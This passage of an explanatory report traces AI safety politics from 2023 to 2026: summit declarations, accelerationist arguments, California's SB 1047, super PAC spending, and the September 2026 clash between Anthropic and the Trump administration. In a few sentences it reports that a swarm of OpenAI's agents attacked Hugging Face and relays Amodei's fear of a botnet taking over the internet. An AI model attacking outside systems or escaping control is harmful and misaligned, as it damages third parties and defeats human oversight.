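Critics worried mainly about biased automated decisions therefore had more reason to object to the change than advocates worried about catastrophe. The US institute also kept testing models after "safety" was removed from its name four months later. The new names were a poor indication of whether either government still studied severe risks.

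### France, India and their own aims

French officials described the Paris summit in terms of independence and access. President Emmanuel Macron wanted "just and open access" to AI for the whole world and rejected "any subjugation", according to The Express Tribune's *France's Macron calls for equal access to AI for all nations* (2025). The organizers' *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* called for AI that served everyone, fitted "our world view" and preserved "our sovereignty".

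France also had commercial goals. The Élysée (2025), the French president's office, hoped a coalition of European companies would produce "international artificial intelligence champions", and France announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments. Macron promoted the country's nuclear power as a source of electricity for data centers. He still spoke of trustworthy AI, but when he described a European model, he emphasized intellectual property, creativity and protecting children.

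India's guiding principle was a Sanskrit phrase it translated as "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". The government widened the agenda from frontier risks to economic growth, social inclusion and sustainability, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). It also had industrial ambitions. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) says India sought to become a counterweight to the United States and China, and *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports a $200 billion investment boost.

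### Did safety advocates cause the retreat?

The hosts' aims are the best-supported explanation for the change in Paris, partly because of the timing. In the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, leaders already called the next meeting the "AI Action Summit". Trump won the election that November and DeepSeek's model came out the following January, so neither event can explain why France chose a different emphasis, though both may have affected what leaders said at the summit.

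The change of US government explains Vance's speech and may have affected the New Delhi declaration. The United States did not sign the Paris declaration, which had a paragraph on safety and referred to gender equality, diversity and the United Nations. It did sign the New Delhi declaration, which had none of these. This would fit with negotiators changing the text to win American support, but it could also reflect India's different aims as host. Dated drafts showing each government's edits would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

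Developing countries had their own reasons to want a wider agenda. In remarks published by the UN, Secretary-General António Guterres warned that most of them were "left out in the cold" while a few countries and companies raced ahead. The later summits were also much larger. Britain had capped attendance at 100 people, while France hosted more than 1,000 from over 100 countries, which CSIS says made consensus harder.

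But governments can want access and still warn about severe risks. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed the Bletchley Declaration, which refers to catastrophe, and the detailed ministerial statement in Seoul. Their interests better explain why development gained more space than why the warnings disappeared.

Competition with China probably mattered more to Vance than to the summits' hosts. China signed the declarations at Bletchley Park, Paris and New Delhi, and the United States and China had jointly acknowledged catastrophic risks in 2023 despite their rivalry. Competition for investment was more widespread. In Paris, the European Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced plans for €200 billion in public and private AI investment, although the EU had some of the strictest AI rules in the world.

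The evidence for a backlash against safety advocates is mostly American. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, which praises Vance's speech, complains that "anti-innovation interest groups" had used earlier summits to try to slow or pause AI development. Vance expressed similar irritation in his remark about hand-wringing. French officials may also have been reacting to the gloomy tone of the Bletchley Park summit, since Macron wanted to convey optimism instead of focusing on risk management, but their stated reasons were sovereignty, access and investment.

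The open letter calling for a pause, one of the advocates' most alarming public appeals, came seven months before the Bletchley summit, where governments were at their most receptive to warnings about catastrophe. A delayed reaction against the advocates is possible, but it is hard to distinguish from the effects of the hosts' commercial interests and the change of president.

### Risk returns in 2026

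Severe risks still came up in diplomacy. The UN Security Council first met on AI risks in 2023 and met on AI again in 2024. On 23 September 2026 it heard from Bengio, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models had attacked in July. Bengio told the council that the dangers were "real and imminent", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

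Amodei asked for an agreement against using AI to develop biological weapons, common testing standards, better verification, and international reports of serious incidents. The governments disagreed about how much of this to do together, as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) describes:

- France, which chaired the session, called for an international framework to regulate AI.
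- Britain said governments could not leave public protection to technology companies, and promised to put AI at the center of its G20 presidency in 2027.
- China wanted stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders.
- The United States opposed a global regulator and preferred that countries build their own expertise and share best practices.

Nineteen months after hosting a summit devoted to opportunity, France was asking for international regulation, which shows how little the language of one summit reveals about a government's later policy. The United States had changed less. The day before, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

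He was more open to an arrangement with China alone. Before he hosted Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September, the two governments discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The next day the US government announced an incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, Reuters reported, and the next exchange was due by November.

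An incident channel between two governments is much narrower than the cooperation promised at Bletchley Park, and it leaves out every other country whose companies or networks an AI system might attack. But unlike anything in the New Delhi declaration, it deals directly with one of the dangers Amodei had raised at the Security Council, and Trump could accept it without agreeing to an international regulator.

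## Accelerationists and industry-funded opposition

Some technologists were making a version of Vance's argument well before he made it in Paris. It appeared in pseudonymous posts in 2022, and one of Silicon Valley's best-known investors took it up in 2023. By August 2025, that investor and others in the industry were funding a super PAC.

### Intelligence and the "will of the universe"

In May 2022 a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The name plays on effective altruism. The announcement came six months before the launch of ChatGPT and ten months before the open letter calling for a pause.

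That July he and others set out their reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on dissipative adaptation, the idea that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture and disperse more energy from its surroundings. They treat life as one such arrangement, and intelligence and capitalism as later, faster ones. They conclude that people should help the process along and follow the "will of the universe" toward civilizations that use more and more energy.

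The conclusion doesn't follow, because a future can be physically likely and still be bad. One reader replied with a story about a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because her decaying body would feed the ecosystem.

The e/acc argument is better without the physics. Intelligence is valuable, there could be far more of it, and a civilization that tried to stay as it is would give up most of that gain. Its proponents add that humans would not exist if every earlier species had been able to block its successors. This is a serious argument, but it works only if the successors are worth having. The proponents say that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones, but offer no evidence.

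The e/acc writers also say that they have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so they would accept machines taking over from people. Marc Andreessen, the best-known accelerationist, opposes restrictions as they do, but he denies that the takeover they look forward to will happen. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) argues that AI has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

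### Markets and the cost of delay

The libertarian argument is that regulators cannot know enough to regulate well. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) borrows it from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among buyers and sellers and that no central authority can collect it. The e/acc writers apply the same reasoning to new technology. They argue that people discover its uses by trying many things at once, and that a regulator with a simple model of a chaotic system will stop some experiments that would have worked.

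Andreessen also expects AI to prevent deaths from car crashes and pandemics, and he calls the deaths that slower development would fail to prevent "a form of murder". His main precedent is nuclear power, where he thinks excessive caution did great harm by holding the technology back. The comparison has some force, since voters are much more likely to notice an accident that a regulator allowed than a cure it delayed.

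He concedes one danger, that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. He proposes enforcing existing laws and using AI for defense. He thinks a ban could not work without worldwide surveillance, because AI is only "math and code". He considers a Chinese victory in AI the greatest risk.

Safety advocates disagree with Andreessen most about trial and error, which is a good way to learn only if people survive the errors. Market prices would also not reflect the harm to victims of an AI-assisted biological attack, because those victims would not be buyers or sellers. Mandatory tests would give regulators some of the knowledge that Hayek said they lack. Andreessen complained in 2023 that nobody had offered a testable hypothesis about dangerous AI. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 was far less serious than human extinction, but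 it is evidence against his claim that people simply control these systems.

### Startups and regulatory capture

Andreessen makes the commercial argument with an old analogy to Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it immoral, while bootleggers wanted a ban so they could profit from selling it illegally. He compares people who sincerely fear AI to the Baptists, and the heads of large AI companies who would gain from rules that keep out competitors to the bootleggers. He says the bootleggers usually win, and cites the banking reforms of 2010, after which the biggest banks got bigger.

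In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) present themselves as defenders of startups against both large companies and the government. They have a point about costs, because a startup with 20 employees may need the same lawyers and audits as a company with 20,000. A rule that a large company can easily afford can therefore ruin a small one. This argument is much weaker when a law exempts small developers, as most frontier AI bills do.

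Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* reports that their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, also has billions of dollars in AI startups. Tech Policy Press' *Parsing the Political Project of Techno-Optimism* argues that the politics of techno-optimism amount to keeping venture capital as lightly taxed and regulated as possible. Andreessen wrote in the June 2023 essay that anyone paid to "foster AI panic" was probably a bootlegger. The writer Alan Jacobs replied, in notes on a copy of the essay, that Andreessen himself gets paid more the more AI succeeds. An interested party can still be right, and the same caution applies to Anthropic when it asks for regulation.

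None of the three arguments is exclusive to one party. Andreessen wrote in the manifesto that some techno-optimists were on the left and some on the right. But he also listed "existential risk" with "sustainability", "social responsibility" and "tech ethics" as labels for a long campaign against technology. Conservatives already disliked several of the others, so readers on the right had a reason to dislike AI safety too.

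### The fight over California's SB 1047

The first major fight over a frontier AI law took place mostly among Democrats. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the bill initially covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order.

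Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol and be able to shut the model down completely, according to CalMatters. Developers would also have had to send their safety plans to the attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model they directly controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety (Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024)). The bill also included whistleblower protections, a duty for operators of computing clusters to know their customers, and a public computing cluster called CalCompute, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

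Gluck (2024) reports in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that OpenAI opposed SB 1047. The Chamber of Commerce asked for a veto, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Several California Democrats in Congress, including Zoe Lofgren, also asked for a veto, and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill. In a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta's Rob Sherman said the bill would make AI less safe, endanger the open-source models that startups rely on, add to a patchwork of rules, and "rely on standards that do not exist".

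Supporters replied in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that the bill set standards for models costing over $100 million to train, and that CalCompute and a new advisory council would help startups and open-source developers. Their argument about startups was stronger than their opponents', since few startups could spend that much on one model. Meta's complaint about standards was fairer, because the federal AI Safety Institute was still writing its guidance. The dispute over open source was harder to settle. The shutdown duty covered only models a developer controlled, but a company might still have withheld a model if it feared liability for what others did with it.

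Wiener made concessions on 15 August, dropping a proposed state Frontier Model Division and the penalty for perjury, according to Bustamante. Bustamante also reports that the state Senate passed the original bill 32 to 1 in May, the Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate then approved it 30 to 9. Engadget gives the Assembly vote as 41 to 9, possibly from an earlier count that day.

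Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and so could give the public a "false sense of security". He also criticized it for applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting.

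Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". He also pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which gave him an economic reason for caution. A year later he signed Wiener's SB 53, which relied on transparency and incident reports, so the cost of the demands seems to have mattered more to him than who made them.

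The companies that fought SB 1047 objected to its costs, and they found allies among Democrats in Democratic-run California. This is evidence that industry opposition can start without a partisan divide. But the vote totals don't show the party of the nine senators who voted no in August, so Republicans in Sacramento may already have been turning against the bill.

Andreessen and Horowitz, two of the industry's most important donors, endorsed Trump in July 2024, and Horowitz said the future of their business was "literally at stake", according to Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (2024). Earlier that month they had promised to support or oppose politicians regardless of party.

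### Leading the Future

Leading the Future launched on 25 August 2025 with backers including Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI company Perplexity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025). *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that the group's targets included both tougher AI laws and the lawmakers behind them.

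By the end of 2025, the super PAC and its affiliates had raised $50.8 million of the $100 million, including $12.5 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz, according to federal filings cited in Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The two men then gave another $25 million, bringing their total to $50 million by April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026).

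Leading the Future also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which campaigns for a national AI framework. The Los Angeles Times reports that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections through two super PACs of its own.

Leading the Future's Republican and Democratic affiliates, funded by the same donors, each appealed to their own party's voters, usually without mentioning AI. American Mission spent nearly $750,000 on advertisements in a Texas Republican primary that called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". In Manhattan, Think Big attacked Alex Bores for having worked at Palantir, a contractor for the immigration agency ICE, because Democrats were angry about Trump's immigration crackdown. Voters learned little from these advertisements about where either party stood on AI, so the advertisements probably did little to polarize them on the issue, whatever the effect on candidates.

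Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a crypto super PAC that, with its affiliates, spent $133 million on congressional races in 2024, including $40 million to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto skeptic. Josh Vlasto, a strategist for Leading the Future, also works for Fairshake. Doug Calidas of ARI, which favors stricter AI rules, told the Los Angeles Times that Democrats and Republicans were both "scared they're going to replicate that model".

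### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores, the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, was the only candidate Leading the Future had opposed as of June 2026, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. He lost the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan to Micah Lasher by 35% to 39%, with most of the votes counted.

Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores, while super PACs that favored AI safety spent more than $19 million to help him. Over $13 million of that came from Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of the Public First network. Another $3.3 million came from a group funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen, and $2.5 million from DREAM NYC, whose backers include AI workers and people with links to effective altruism.

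Spending on the two sides was close to even. Bores had more than twice as much help from AI groups as Lasher did, but former mayor Michael Bloomberg put at least $10 million behind Lasher. Together with Leading the Future's money, that brought the total on Lasher's side to more than $18 million. Governor Kathy Hochul and Jerry Nadler, who was giving up the seat, also supported Lasher.

The attacks may even have helped Bores. When Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025, traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave him a 10% chance and Lasher 61%. The day before the vote, they gave him 31% and Lasher 68%. Between the two candidates, Bores's share of the odds rose from about 14% to 31%. The fight brought him national press coverage, and he told the Los Angeles Times early on that the group's openness about its motives had been "nothing but a benefit". But he also campaigned for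 seven months, and a great deal of money was spent on his behalf, so the effect of the attacks cannot be inferred from the change in the odds.

Leading the Future did not gain a reliable ally either. Lasher had called for a national moratorium on building data centers, and he said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either of the AI companies involved. The campaign may still have worked as a warning to other legislators, which was probably its purpose, but that effect is very hard to measure because legislators who decide not to sponsor a bill leave no record.

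### Midterm spending and results

Published totals for the two sides differ because some are for pledges, some for money raised and some for money spent. The spending figures and election results below come from NDTV Profit.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | $100 million at launch; later $140 million committed | Early goal of $50 million |
| Raised by the end of 2025 | $50.8 million, with affiliates | No donations disclosed |
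| Spent on the Bores race | More than $8 million | More than $13 million (June count); $15 million (November count) |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |

Two of Leading the Future's races were still uncalled when NDTV Profit published these results. The $80 million that Scripps News reported for Public First's super PAC was money raised, so it does not conflict with the $63 million spent.

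The success rates are weak evidence of which side persuaded more voters. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, some with hardly any record on AI, and most of them would have won anyway. Public First spent about $3.7 million per candidate it backed, compared with about $1.1 million for Leading the Future, though both figures include the Bores race. Public First's larger expenditures included support for Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who narrowly won her primary.

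A winning candidate may not vote the way a donor wants. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's top beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" and said AI could "destroy our kids". Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, distanced himself from it in October and said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. But Leading the Future only has to block or weaken bills, whereas Public First needs both chambers and the president to agree on one.

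### What came before each step

If success by AI safety advocates provoked the opposition, each new step by accelerationists should follow an advance by the advocates.

| Date | Step by opponents | What advocates had achieved | Business interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2022 | First e/acc posts | No major law or public campaign | None stated |
| June 2023 | Andreessen's essay on AI | The pause letter; calls for regulation in Congress | AI investments |
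| October 2023 | *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* | Biden's order was two weeks away | AI and other technology investments |
| December 2023 | Horowitz pledges to fund candidates | Biden's order, with its computing threshold | AI, crypto and biotechnology |
| July 2024 | *The Little Tech Agenda*; Trump endorsement | SB 1047 had passed the state Senate | AI, crypto, acquisitions, a proposed tax on unrealized gains |
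| August 2025 | Leading the Future launches | New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act; the Senate had voted 99–1 against blocking state laws | Cost of state AI laws |

In the first e/acc posts, the writers already objected to "anti-AGI factions of EA". AI safety had very little influence on policy then, so they disliked its ideas and cannot have been reacting to its success.

Marc Andreessen's essay is the best evidence that advocacy provoked opposition. He told an interviewer in June 2023 that a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and that he could not let demands for regulation continue unanswered (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). Opponents have reasons to blame advocates, but Andreessen gave this explanation within weeks of publishing the essay. Some of the pressure he described came from the industry, since Sam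 Altman had asked a Senate subcommittee for regulation that May.

In *Politics and the Future*, Horowitz (2023) announced that his firm would get involved in politics "for the first time". He wanted AI to obey the law but opposed "regulating math, FLOPs" (the computing operations used to train a model). This was probably a response to an order Biden had signed six weeks earlier, which set a threshold in those units. But Horowitz also gave crypto and biotechnology as reasons for getting involved, and AI safety advocates had nothing to do with crypto regulation.

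The launch of Leading the Future is harder to interpret. Safety advocates had lost SB 1047 and Biden's executive order by then, but the Senate's vote eight weeks earlier had left states free to pass more AI laws. Not all state AI laws came from the safety movement. Colorado's 2024 law on automated decisions, which also worried the industry, dealt mainly with discrimination.

In 2025 Andreessen and Horowitz gave nearly as much to Fairshake ($23.8 million) as to Leading the Future ($25 million), another sign that they would have fought costly AI rules no matter who proposed them. The advocates' successes more likely affected the campaign's timing and targets. Bores probably would not have been its first target if he had not sponsored the RAISE Act.

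The opposition also provoked a response from the advocates. Brad Carson of Public First told the Los Angeles Times that Leading the Future had been "the forcing function" for his group, because the AI industry was trying to repeat what the crypto industry had done. By the summer of 2026, both sides were citing their opponents' money in their own fundraising.

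## Alarming statements, sweeping proposals and their use by opponents

Opponents of AI safety rules often quote safety advocates, especially their statements about extinction, air strikes and long bans. They have used these statements against bills that mainly require companies to produce safety plans and incident reports.

### Air strikes on data centers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did not sign the 2023 pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. A week after the letter appeared, TIME published his essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He wrote that building superhuman AI under anything like present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth.

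Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would track advanced chips, cap the computing power allowed for training, and lower the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster, he said the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also thought nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

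The next day, at a White House briefing, Peter Doocy of Fox News quoted the line about everyone dying and asked whether the press secretary agreed that it did not sound good. People laughed. Doocy left out the ban and the air strikes, and his question implied, if anything, that a Democratic administration should worry more about AI.

Marc Andreessen used the essay for the opposite purpose that June. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, he wrote that believers in AI risk wanted restrictions up to and including "military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war". Yudkowsky did want governments to use force, but Andreessen left out the international agreement and the condition that a country had broken the ban. His larger distortion was to treat one man's plan as typical of a movement he called a cult, and to use it to argue against regulation in general.

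Yudkowsky soon added that he meant lawful force by governments and opposed violence by individuals. This is relevant to whether he is to blame for threats against AI companies, but it doesn't make his plan more moderate.

### The pause letter and limits on computing

The pause letter asked for much less, but opponents also used it. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said a six-month pause would simply benefit China. The computer scientist Andrew Ng called the idea terrible innovation policy. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later, which made it easy to say that signatories wanted rivals to stop while they caught up. Critics concerned with present harms, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, criticized the letter for fearmongering and hype, a charge that accelerationists also make.

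Some people who favor AI safety rules also rejected the pause. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He compared studying the risks on 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Opponents who treat his plan as the pause letter's successor omit his disagreement with the letter.

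Other advocates have proposed much longer or stricter limits. In 2024 the campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, which called for preventing superintelligence for 20 years. The same year Gladstone AI, in a report commissioned by the State Department, recommended making it illegal to train models using more than a set amount of computing power. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggested that nobody should own more than eight of 2024's most advanced chips without international monitoring.

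Andreessen's objection that a ban would require worldwide surveillance is fair against a limit of eight chips. It is much weaker against Biden's executive order or New York's RAISE Act, which used computing thresholds to decide which developers had to disclose information. Ben Horowitz blurred this difference when he complained in 2023 about "regulating math". The fear has some basis, since a reporting threshold could later become a limit, but until then it would affect a company very differently from a limit.

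### Jack Clark and David Sacks

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* in his newsletter on 13 October 2025. He described a child who is afraid of shapes in the dark, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes. With AI, he wrote, people turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature". He also called himself an optimist about technology and made the modest request that companies listen to the public's worries and disclose more about their systems.

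David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, replied the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. His reply did not address Clark's optimism or request for disclosure. California had enacted SB 53 two weeks earlier, and Anthropic was the only major AI lab to back it, according to Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

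Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of using its influence in California to impose rules on the whole country. He said effective altruists and safety groups had long been allied with the left and were angry at losing influence. Sacks later made much the same charge against what he called a "Doomer Industrial Complex." According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), he applies the phrase to a well-funded network that includes former Biden officials.

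On 21 October 2025, Dario Amodei published a reply rejecting "inaccurate claims" about Anthropic's policies, without naming Sacks. He said he strongly agreed with Vice President JD Vance that AI should help people and that companies should minimize its harmful uses. He also pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, which is a good answer to the complaint about startups, at least for that law.

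Within a week, a disagreement about a disclosure law became partly a dispute about who had opposed Trump. Reid Hoffman, whose venture capital firm had invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys". Sacks answered that Hoffman was the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump, and Musk endorsed Sacks.

### September 2026, day by day

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that the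 post drew more than 125 million views.

By the next morning, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), had agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

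Both men added qualifications that received less attention. Hubinger said current models were not an extinction threat, and Coxon told CNN the same. Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried about what the pressure to win would do later.

Journalists also lost some of the detail. ITPro's *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax"* replaced Hubinger's time frame of a decade with "the near future". Raj (2026), in *I'm telling you, it's a hoax*, attributed Hubinger's 10% estimate to one of the researchers who had quit, although Hubinger still worked at Anthropic.

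Coxon's own words were alarming without any exaggeration by opponents. He told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, and compared AI development to "Terminator" in an interview with CBS News (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, 2026). He told the BBC that without a slowdown there was "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future", according to Business Today's *'Strong chance that we could all die'*.

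The first criticism came from the industry. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face said that asking Coxon about extinction was "like asking your AC guy about climate change", though he later offered to help with Amodei's proposals. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, suggested at a Goldman Sachs conference that alarm about AI and cybersecurity helped security companies create demand. Basu reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election and to competition from open-source AI, but cites no evidence for this.

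On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown how badly things could go. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

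Sam Altman and Musk, who had sided with Sacks the year before, supported Amodei that weekend, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Musk said research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Trump responded on Monday 14 September, first with the "SICK conspiracy" and "guardrails" posts. He said his administration had stopped AI "people" like Amodei from doing bad things, and that Amodei was now pretending to be a "perfect little angel". He then phoned Huang, who was on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, and told the audience over the speaker that "the robots will not be taking over" and "the whole thing is a hoax" (Scribner, 2026, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*).

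Trump also said during the call that "we have to be a little bit careful" and prudent, but that this did not mean stopping an industry (International Business Times' *Trump Crashes Jensen Huang's Stage Talk*). Huang was milder than the president, praising Coxon's courage and saying companies should pause if they felt out of control, but he called predictions of the end of the world unscientific. He had a large stake in the argument, since Nvidia's shares fell 3.4% that day as investors worried about a slowdown in AI spending (Hindustan Times' *Nvidia CEO takes call from Trump on stage*).

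Trump was answering Amodei's essay, but he mostly attacked the claim that AI would destroy the world, which was much closer to what Coxon had said than to Amodei's warning about botnets. It is also easier to mock the idea of robots taking over than to explain why outside evaluators should not work inside AI companies.

By 15 September the administration had turned against effective altruism. The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and its under secretary Emil Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology (Scribner 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Two days later, Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was using memes to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

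Conservative media took up the theme. AFP reports that the New York Post called the movement a "wacky cult" and the Daily Caller wrote of an "AI Doomsday Cartel". In another post, Trump said the people warning about AI and data centers were working for others who did not have the country's interests in mind (Mother Jones' *The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained* (2026)).

In the same week Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, published an essay in The Free Press. He began with Coxon and argued that effective altruists were using panic to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans. According to Free Press Journal, he also cited Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's best-known donor, who promised to give away his fortune to protect humanity and went to prison for stealing billions from his customers. The Free Press presented the essay as a counterweight to warnings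 it had published from Niall Ferguson and Daniel Kokotajlo. Palantir sells AI systems to the military, so Sankar too was defending a commercial interest.

Other researchers were leaving their jobs that month. Bilal Chughtai resigned from Google DeepMind, saying humanity might be running out of time. Josh Engels said he had left DeepMind three weeks earlier for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

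### The memo about Amodei

In the week of 21 September, a memo attacking effective altruism began circulating in the White House. Axios obtained a copy and reported that the author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work at the White House (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*). AFP later called it "a White House memo", which suggests a more official document than Axios described.

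The author wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put foreigners before citizens, "shrimp over families", and possible machine minds before Americans. The memo also raised abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds". It did not directly tie these subjects to Amodei but named him and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the movement's network. A senior official told Axios that the White House had advised months earlier against a meeting between Amodei and Trump because "Dario's a little too weird".

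Some of the connections in the memo are real. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, a leading effective altruist who now works at Anthropic and once ran Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety. But the memo's list of grievances doesn't explain what Amodei wanted the government to do. Its author gave Trump reasons to dislike the people asking for regulation, and most of those reasons would apply equally if they were asking for weaker rules.

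### The opponents' reasons

Opponents also argue that nobody elected the people who would oversee AI. The Dossier objects that the outside evaluators in Amodei's plan would come from the same San Francisco circles as the people they evaluate. Amodei named METR as an example, and Engels had just moved there from DeepMind. Qualified evaluators are bound to come from a small field at first, which is a good reason for a public body to choose them, or at least to set rules on conflicts of interest.

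Coxon made a related complaint about accountability, writing that nobody should launch a gamble like superintelligence "from a private company's Slack". He wanted outsiders to restrain the companies, but Sankar feared that those outsiders would be effective altruists.

Opponents also say that a few donors finance the movement. The Dossier names Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic who gave heavily to Kamala Harris's campaign. Moskovitz does fund a large share of AI safety work, and groups that depend on one donor may hesitate to contradict him. But recipients do not always support their donors' politics. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and OpenAI's president later became a founding donor to Leading the Future.

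The opposition's money is at least as concentrated, and some of it has also paid for alarming messages. In spring 2026, Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, financed a social media campaign, according to a Wired investigation summarized by The Insider. Marketing agencies offered influencers $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's technology as a threat. A suggested script warned that China could obtain "my children's" personal data.

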